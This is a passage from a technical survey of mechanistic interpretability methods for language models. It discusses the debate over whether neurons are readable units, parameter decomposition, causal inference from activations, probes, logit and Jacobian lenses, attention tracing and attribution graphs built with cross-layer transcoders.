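He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered coarser categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that small networks have to pack unrelated features together, which should have made the smallest versions the hardest to interpret.

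Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He treats these as offshoots of one job. That explanation is plausible where someone has watched the neuron develop during training, but it also makes the claim that a neuron has one job hard to refute, because a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two topics after the fact.

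Goodfire's follow-up study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies more on predictions. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token, the model's loss, the average error of its predictions, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones it affected, and found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

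They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that saw only the description could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token corpus. The second test is the most relevant to attribution because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The first is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles the topic that activates a neuron.

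A separate project in Anthropic's fellowship programme addressed the same dispute by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as which inputs make it fire (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. Judged by its inputs it is polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the answer. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model misstate a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

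In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. For detection, the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

### Replies to the case for neurons

Several researchers rejected the October essay's broad conclusion. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. IBTimes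 UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. These comments came before the November study, so they do not address its measurements.

A reply that does address them came from a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. In all four families of dense models, meaning models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons, however, rose:

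| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also point out that Goodfire's test left one part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons in that test, and not 7.8%. If the researcher ranks all the active neurons together, 12% are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons saw them. The group had not yet checked whether this also happens in the model Goodfire used.

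These numbers are a serious problem for reading everything a model does on a token, but they matter less for attributing one behaviour. The loss covers every aspect of every prediction, while a logit difference, such as the one between "have" and "has", isolates one choice. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for that choice.

Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If ablating weak activations raises the loss by 3 on one token in 10,000 and does nothing elsewhere, the average rises by 0.0003, too little to notice. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the related concern that the choice of prompts affects how clean a network appears, and that researchers took up interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A mechanism that matters only on unusual prompts could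 depend on the activations that the sparsity test discards.

Some direct evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet is much older than the language models in this dispute, and Cammarata argues that architecture makes a large difference, so the result may not carry over to them.

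Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That is a good reason to give more weight to the claims outsiders have tested. Findings from Transluce and Anthropic's fellows support the narrower claim that neurons are often usable units. The 90% figure has no comparable support, though inneratom-ai have announced a test of it.

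Part of the disagreement may come from asking about superposition in the whole network rather than in each part. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons, and every layer has to share it, so it has more need to compress. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, researchers can study MLP layers neuron by neuron but still need another way to separate what the residual stream carries.

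### Decomposing the weights

Neurons and SAE features both describe activations. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. The reasoning is that the weights are what the model has learned, while patterns in its activations may come from the data. A researcher looks for components that add up to the model's weights, with only a few needed on any one input.

A small case shows why the inputs matter. Let a layer's weight matrix be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. One way to write it as a sum of two simple matrices is

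I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1).

Another is

I = q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ, with q₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and q₂ = (1, −1)/√2.

Both decompositions are exact, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer either. But if every input to the model lies along e₁ or e₂, each input needs only one component of the first decomposition and both components of the second, so parameter decomposition would yield the first.

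Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues turned this idea into a training procedure in 2025, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. They split the full list of a network's weights θ into components P₁, P₂ and so on, and trained the components to meet three conditions:

- the components sum to θ;
- on each input, the few components with the largest estimated effects reproduce the network's output when the others are removed;
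- each component is simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank.

A component can extend over several layers, unlike a neuron or a feature from an ordinary SAE. The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, which made the tests more demanding than a readability score. The method recovered features from superposition in the kind of network that Elhage and colleagues had studied, with one component for each input feature. It also separated functions that shared neurons within a layer, and identified mechanisms spread over two layers. But the networks were tiny, the method needed a lot of computation, and the results were sensitive to its settings.

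One weakness was the way the method chose which components to keep. It estimated their effects from gradients, which can be wrong when the network is strongly nonlinear. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey replaced this step in stochastic parameter decomposition. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of the simplest possible pieces,

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

and trained a small auxiliary network to predict how important each piece is on each input, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. During training they multiplied every piece by a random number between g_c and 1 and required the output to stay the same. A piece with g_c = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g_c = 0 may be partly or completely removed, so the model's output must not depend on it. A further penalty pushes the importance values towards zero. The training procedure thus tests the decomposition by intervention, over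 and over and with many pieces weakened at once.

This version recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks more accurately, was less sensitive to its settings, and handled somewhat larger models. The pieces are small, so a researcher may still have to group several of them into one mechanism, and must judge separately which ones belong together.

Goodfire has since applied a successor, VPD, to a language model. In the MLP layers, VPD found fewer pieces in use than there are neurons, which Linsefors cites as evidence in the dispute over neurons. If the weights of those layers contained many more mechanisms than neurons, one would expect VPD to find more pieces than neurons. But nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so the count could also be low because VPD merged or missed some of them.

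## What weights and activations show without an experiment

Once the researcher has chosen the units, running the model once on a prompt gives their activations, and the weights that connect them are already available. Activations rarely distinguish between two possible causes that rise and fall together, but weights often do, because they are part of the equations that produce the model's answer. The researcher can read a unit's effect from the weights only where its path to the output is simple. Otherwise, the researcher has to change the unit and compute the result.

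### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The symptom and aspirin examples below come from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026).

| Level | Quantity | Everyday question | Question about a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y ∣ x) | What does a symptom tell us about a disease? | Does this activation predict the answer "Mary"? |
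| Intervention | P(y ∣ do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | How often does the answer change if someone overwrites the activation? |
| Counterfactual | P(y_x ∣ x′, y′) | I took aspirin and the headache went away. Would it have gone anyway? | The model answered "Mary" here. Would it have done so with a different activation? |

In the last row, x′ and y′ are what actually happened, and y_x is the value Y would have had if X had been x. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) explains that a model that can be used to answer questions at one level can also be used to answer those below it, but in general not those above. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual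 questions. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) gives an example in which several quite different causal models exactly reproduce the same table of probabilities for two yes-or-no variables. One of these models has no hidden common cause, and another reverses cause and effect.

Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The figure is rough because a language model made the first ratings, under human oversight, and those ratings depended on how it classified verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

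### A causal model with no hidden variables

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model's network itself as the causal model. The prompt is the only outside condition, and every activation follows from the prompt and earlier activations by a fixed formula. Researchers know this model "with complete certainty", down to the individual parameters. Nothing outside the network can confound a comparison, whereas in most sciences the equations are unknown and an unmeasured common cause can always be behind a correlation. An activation inside the network can still confound a comparison if it drives two others and the researcher records only those two, but the researcher can check it.

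Knowing the equations also makes counterfactuals easier. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) sets out the usual procedure, which is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out what would have followed under the same conditions. A researcher can observe the result in a network by rerunning the prompt with that variable changed, which isn't possible for a patient with a headache.

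Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have written if its layer 5 activations had been those for the Colosseum. They argue that ordinary patching can't answer this because it lacks the necessary structural model. That seems too strict when the question is about the activations themselves, because the prompt is known and the network supplies all the equations. Their objection is stronger when the question is about a concept such as "location", because overwriting a layer may change several concepts at once, and nobody can say exactly which ones stayed fixed.

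There are no hidden variables to worry about, but McGrath and colleagues note that it is unclear which parameters to group into one unit, because the parameters are enormously numerous and have no obvious meaning. They ablated whole layers and acknowledged that this was probably too coarse. There are also too many combinations to test, since ablating every subset of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs per prompt.

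Finding that one unit affects another is also not very informative. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on a neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream of it, which only reproduces the network's wiring. An attribution therefore needs the size of the unit's effect on a stated behaviour.

### Two activations that always agree

Suppose a network contains two activations, u and v, and computes its output as y = 2u. On every prompt in the dataset, u and v are equal. A researcher who has only the recorded values of u, v and y can fit y = au + bv perfectly with any a and b that sum to 2, including 2u, 2v and u + v. More prompts where u and v are equal would not show which formula the network uses.

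Standard statistical remedies can make matters worse by producing a wrong answer that looks definite. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, returns the single answer u + v here, because a² + b² is smallest when a and b are both 1.

Changing one activation settles the question. On a prompt where u and v are both 3, the three formulas give:

| Formula | Undisturbed | v set to 0 | u set to 0 |
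|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2u | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| y = 2v | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| y = u + v | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Reading the weights also shows that y does not depend on v, because the weight from v to y is zero. Reading is as good as an experiment here, since only one multiplication lies between u and y. With ten layers between them, the weights would still determine the answer, but the practical way to find it would be to run the model.

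The table assumes that neither activation feeds into the other. Suppose instead that the network computes u, copies it to v, and then outputs y = 2v. Setting u to zero now reduces the output from 6 to 0, even though the last step doesn't use u. The *total effect* of a change includes everything that follows from it. The *direct effect* is what remains when every other activation is held at its recorded value. In this network, u has a large total effect on y and no direct effect. Several tools for reading a network measure only direct effects.

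### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. A typical probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. If the probe does well on new text, the property is decodable at that layer. This is evidence of association. In the u and v example, a probe trained on v would predict the output perfectly, although the network never uses v.

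A capable probe can score well even when there is no linguistic property to find. Joshi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomly assigned control labels. Some probes still reached high accuracy, apparently by memorising the labels, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with its score on random labels.

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can decode, researchers can erase the information and see what happens. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). For a unit vector w that carries the property, the simplest erasure is

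h′ = h − (w · h) w

which removes everything h contains along w. Since other directions may carry the property too, their method trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction as well, and repeats this until probes fail. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test as four checks:

- the model contains the information;
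- the model predicts words less well without it;
- the loss is greater than when the researcher removes the same amount of random information;
- adding the information back restores most of the performance.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not imply that later layers use the information. Earlier layers may have already used it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly reports that in GPT-2, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much a property mattered. The experiment removed the attention heads most important for each of five linguistic properties. Each removal increased the model's loss more than removing random heads did, and removing the heads for named entities increased it most, by 4.22. These increases are hard to interpret, because a head that carries entity information probably carries other information too.

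Erasure can mislead whether or not it changes the model's behaviour. The repeated procedure removes many dimensions and may remove unrelated information with them, so the 2025 study recommends two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. If erasure has no effect, the model may still be using the information, because a redundant copy elsewhere could preserve the behaviour.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list what such an ablation test assumes. The concept has to occupy a limited part of the activations, the ablation has to remove all of it, and the change in behaviour has to come from removing the concept, not something else removed with it. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section stating its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A larger check of 30 papers found no such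 section either, but its two coders read only titles and abstracts, which would rarely show whether a paper had one.

### Direct logit attribution

Since the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, a researcher can calculate how much each component adds to the logit difference. This is direct logit attribution. For a component c in a model like the one McGrath and colleagues studied, the formula is

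contribution of c = (o_c / σ) G · (w_Mary − w_John)

Here o_c is the component's output at the final position, and w_Mary and w_John are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two names. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by σ, a measure of the stream's overall size, and multiplies it by learned gains G.

McGrath and colleagues show that if σ keeps its recorded value, this contribution equals the component's direct effect relative to an output of zero. The two are equal because the path from the component to the logits is linear once σ is fixed. A researcher can therefore learn the exact result of an intervention without carrying it out, which few other observational tools allow.

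A layer's direct contribution to the output does not include its indirect effects. McGrath and colleagues compared direct contributions with the effects of ablation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts. Ablating early layers had large total effects, but their direct effects were close to zero, so a ranking by direct contribution would have put these layers near the bottom.

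Some heads have no direct effect on the answer because of the position where they write. In the Mary and John task, the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small write at the second "John", but the model predicts the answer at the later word "to", so their output can affect the answer only through another head. Direct logit attribution therefore gives them exactly zero, although changing their outputs can greatly reduce the logit difference.

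A later component may also undo a direct contribution. In a toy example from McGrath and colleagues, one component adds x to the output and a later one adds −x in response, so the first component's direct effect is x but its total effect is zero. They found that some late MLP layers in Chinchilla behaved partly like this, lowering the leading answer's score more when earlier attention layers had raised it.

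### Reading the stream partway through

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This produces a ranking of tokens, as if that layer were the last. The method works only if the intermediate layer represents information in the same directions as the last one. Early layers often do not, and the lens then returns nonsense. The tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer. Because the translation is trained to predict the model's output, it can use anything correlated with that output, a weakness it shares with probes.

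Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In this case, its entries measure how much each number in the final residual stream would change after a tiny change to each number in an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

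where ℓ is the layer, t the position of the change, and t′ the same position or any later one. Applying the lens to an activation h then means computing

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the final rescaling, W_U the unembedding matrix and softmax the function that turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves h unchanged. Because the average includes effects on later positions, the Jacobian lens can pick up concepts that the model is not about to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply", it counted to five, while the lens listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts".

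A derivative measures the effect of a very small intervention, so the matrix J_ℓ contains causal information. But it averages these effects over other prompts. If a direction raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 on half of them and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is zero, even though the direction changes the logit on every prompt. A direction with a large average effect may also have no effect on the prompt in question.

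Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the model used a concept by swapping an activation's coordinates on two concepts' lens vectors and running the rest of the model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) likewise notes that reading a concept from an intermediate state does not establish that later computation uses it.

The lens works with single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last layers they reflect the upcoming output instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

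Some of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original lens weights all token positions equally, even those with very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the results with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

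### Tracing attention from one run

None of these tools explains why an attention head looks where it does. Franco and colleagues address this with ACC++, the method they used to trace a separate circuit for every Mary and John prompt. A head scores how strongly position d should attend to position s by comparing their residual streams:

score(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s

where Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Ω can be written as a sum of simple matrices, Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, each of which matches one direction at the receiving position with one at the source. Since x_d is itself a sum of earlier components' outputs o_c, the score splits exactly into one term for every pairing of a component with a direction:

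score(d, s) = Σ_c Σ_k σ_k (o_c · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

ACC++ treats each term as a candidate signal and estimates how much it contributes to the attention from d to s. It removes candidates in order, starting with the largest contributor, and recalculates the attention until it falls below a threshold. The threshold is 1.5 to 2.5 times the share each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The components that produced the removed signals become part of the circuit. If any of them are attention heads, the method repeats the analysis to find what caused their attention, working backwards through the model. It applies the same procedure to signals at the source position.

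Franco and colleagues emphasise that this takes only one run of the model. The evidence is still interventional, because each removal is a small experiment, although the method calculates its result from the head's known equation instead of running it through the network. But the evidence covers only one attention decision and does not by itself show an effect on the answer. Franco and colleagues tested that separately on the Mary and John task, where intervening on the signals changed the model's performance more than intervening on random signals.

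ACC++ traces attention heads but does not explain MLP outputs. When Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the trace shows the MLP in layer 17 writing a signal that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas". That head then moves information about "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The trace cannot show why the MLP wrote the signal. Attribution graphs trace that step by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders.

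### When reading is enough

Reading the weights and activations gives a part's exact effect when the path from it to the output is linear. Attention shows what can go wrong when it is not. A signal that adds 2 to every token's score leaves the attention unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The predecessor of ACC++ used a linear approximation, and Franco and colleagues found that this added spurious components to its circuits. On the Mary and John task, its graphs for Gemma-2 2B had 7,086 connections on average, compared with 215 for ACC++. For GPT-2 small, the figures were 639 and 154. ACC++ also defines a signal more narrowly, which accounts for part of the reduction.

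A researcher who relies on recorded activations instead of weights needs the possible causes to vary independently. If u and v had varied independently, the regression would have returned 2 and 0, as long as nothing else that affected the output was correlated with them. In natural text, possible causes often vary together. If all the positive reviews in a dataset are about films and all the negative ones are about hotels, a direction that separates them may represent sentiment, topic or both. Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic to make the general point that no analysis can separate two properties that always change together in the data.

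When a model has redundancy, direct logit attribution can correctly measure what a layer adds without showing how the rest of the model would respond to losing it. McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct contribution would suggest, but it usually did less, because later layers compensated. This effect was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where compensation made up about 70% of the loss.

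### Can more data replace experiments?

Even if reading weights and activations often fails because the units are wrong or the causes overlap, a better algorithm might still recover the true factors from enough recordings. Causal representation learning assumes that underlying factors c, such as sentiment and topic, produce the observed data x through an unknown function, x = g(c), and studies when c can be recovered from x alone.

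For nonlinear functions, independent samples are not enough without further assumptions, however many there are. Suppose there are two independent, continuous factors. Convert each one to a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution, giving z₁ and z₂, and then mix them:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables are also independent and have the same bell-curve distribution. Reversing the first conversion produces two factors with the same statistics as the originals, but each is a mix of the two originals. A different function g turns them into the same data, so we can't tell from the data which factors are the originals. An SAE avoids this problem only to the extent that its assumption of sparse features is correct.

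Interventions on the factors can remove the ambiguity. How many it takes depends on what one is willing to assume:

- *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) assumes little about g and uses several interventions on each factor, each setting it to a fixed value. A single one constrains the solution only around the value chosen.
- Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the causal graph among hidden variables with at most one intervention per variable, without knowing which variable each intervention changes. Their result is for measurement models, in which the observed variables are readings of the hidden ones.
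- *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that, for two factors, undisturbed data and one intervention on each are enough under its assumptions.
- *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) extends the guarantee to any number of factors, with two interventions on each and no restriction on the form of g or on how the factors affect one another.
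- If g is linear and one intervention can fix several factors at once, 2⌈log₂ n⌉ interventions are enough for n factors, according to a result discussed in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024). For 1,000 factors that means 20 interventions instead of 2,000. The same number may not be enough if each intervention draws new values at random instead of fixing them.

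These guarantees say that the factors can be recovered only up to harmless changes, such as their order and scale, and they assume that the data determine the factors uniquely. It is doubtful that language models meet the conditions. If features are in superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, and its activations determine the features only if few are active at a time. The theorems also assume exact knowledge of the data's distribution, which researchers have to estimate in practice. That estimate was the main bottleneck in the simulations behind the two-intervention result.

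The larger problem is that the theorems require interventions on the factors. A researcher can overwrite any activation in a network, but cannot set "sentiment" to a chosen value without already knowing how the model represents it. The researcher could change the text instead, but most edits change several properties together. This problem arises when attributing behaviour to concepts, rather than to neurons or attention heads, which are given in advance.

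Sparse shift autoencoders are one attempt to meet the conditions. They learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, and provably recover those concepts if the pairs are varied enough. If sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the method cannot separate them. Joshi and colleagues, some of whom developed the method, add that uniquely recovering a concept does not show that the model uses it in its computation.

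### What prompts can isolate when the weights are closed

Users of many commercial models can't see the weights or activations, but they can change the prompt. Joshi and colleagues classify this as an intervention on the input. It shows the total effect of the change on the output. If the service returns log-probabilities, users can still compute the usual measure, the logit difference, by subtracting the log-probability of "John" from that of "Mary".

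Carefully chosen prompts can distinguish between explanations based on properties of the text. Wang and colleagues added a second mention of Mary to test whether the model was naming the recipient or the person mentioned only once. Somebody without access to the weights could have run the same test. When two properties may affect each other, such as the order of the names and which name is repeated, the researcher needs to test all four combinations. Edits should also keep the length and the number of tokens the same where possible, because changing either may affect the answer.

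Results like these narrow down the internal mechanism but don't locate it. If the answer depends on the order of the names, a mechanism that ignores order can't be the whole explanation, but several attention heads could carry the information about order. If two quantities u and v are equal on every possible prompt, a network that computes 2u gives the same answers as one that computes 2v, so only someone who can inspect or alter the network can tell which it computes.

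## Tracing one answer through an attribution graph

MLP layers are the main obstacle to reading a language model's computation from its weights, because they make most paths to the output nonlinear. Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025, replaces these layers with learned features that affect one another linearly on any given prompt. It produces an attribution graph, which shows the features active on that prompt and how much each one contributes to later features and to the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

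Two earlier papers laid much of the groundwork. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traced circuits using a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) pointed out that such circuits are strictly linear for a given input once the attention patterns are fixed.

### The cross-layer transcoder

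An ordinary transcoder reproduces the output of one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features there are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier layers:

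ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Training minimises

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖w_i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

Here y^ℓ is the true MLP output, w_i^ℓ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The first term penalises errors at every layer, and the second penalises activity. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows when a feature that is already clearly active becomes stronger. If c‖w‖ is 1, the penalty is about 0.1λ for an activation of 0.1, 0.995λ for an activation of 3, and practically the same for an activation of 6. The penalty comes close to counting the active features, so it pushes their activations below their true strength less than the penalty in a standard sparse autoencoder does.

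The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information that it will need later. With one transcoder per layer, the same concept therefore appears in the graph repeatedly. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature write to several layers, so it can represent the concept with one feature.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

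### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model. Its attention heads run as usual, but they now read from a slightly wrong residual stream. So do the CLT's encoders, which were trained only on the original model's activations. Errors can therefore build up from layer to layer. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, a model whose predictions differ from the original's this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

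They therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

- The attention patterns, and the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream when it rescales it, keep the values they had in the original run.
- At every layer and token position, a fixed error term makes up the difference between the CLT's reconstruction and the true MLP output.

On that prompt, the local model's activations and logits match the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are good. A CLT that always returned zero would match just as well, because the error terms would then contain every MLP output in full.

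### Edges

An attribution graph has four types of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is a virtual weight:

w(s→t) = Σ_{ℓ_s≤ℓ<ℓ_t} (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

Feature s reads at layer ℓ_s and feature t at layer ℓ_t. Feature s writes the vector d_s^ℓ at layer ℓ, and feature t reads along the direction e_t. The matrix J^ℓ accounts for every route between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. It excludes routes through other features, because those features have their own edges.

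Suppose s reads at layer 2, t reads at layer 4 at the same token position, and no attention head or rescaling intervenes, so J^ℓ leaves vectors unchanged. If s writes (0.4, 0.1) at layer 2 and (0.2, 0.3) at layer 3, and t reads along (2, 1), the virtual weight is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. When s has a strength of 3, the edge is 4.8. If the other edges into t add up to −1.3 and t has a threshold of 2, its total input is 3.5 and it is active. On a prompt where s has a strength of 1, the same virtual weight gives an edge of 1.6. If the other inputs stay the same, the total is 0.3 and t is inactive.

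The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so attribution within the local model is exact. A gradient through the original MLP layers would only be approximate. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a given node.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total going into the same node, which gives a matrix A of shares. A node's influence includes its effects along paths of any length:

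B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a token supplies 10% of the answer's input directly, and also 60% of the input to a feature that supplies 50% of the answer's input, the token's influence on the answer is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because these percentages are calculated from absolute values, inputs of +5 and −5 both count as influential even though they cancel out.

By default the method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, different thresholds gave these graphs:

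| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from the features and tokens kept in the graph.

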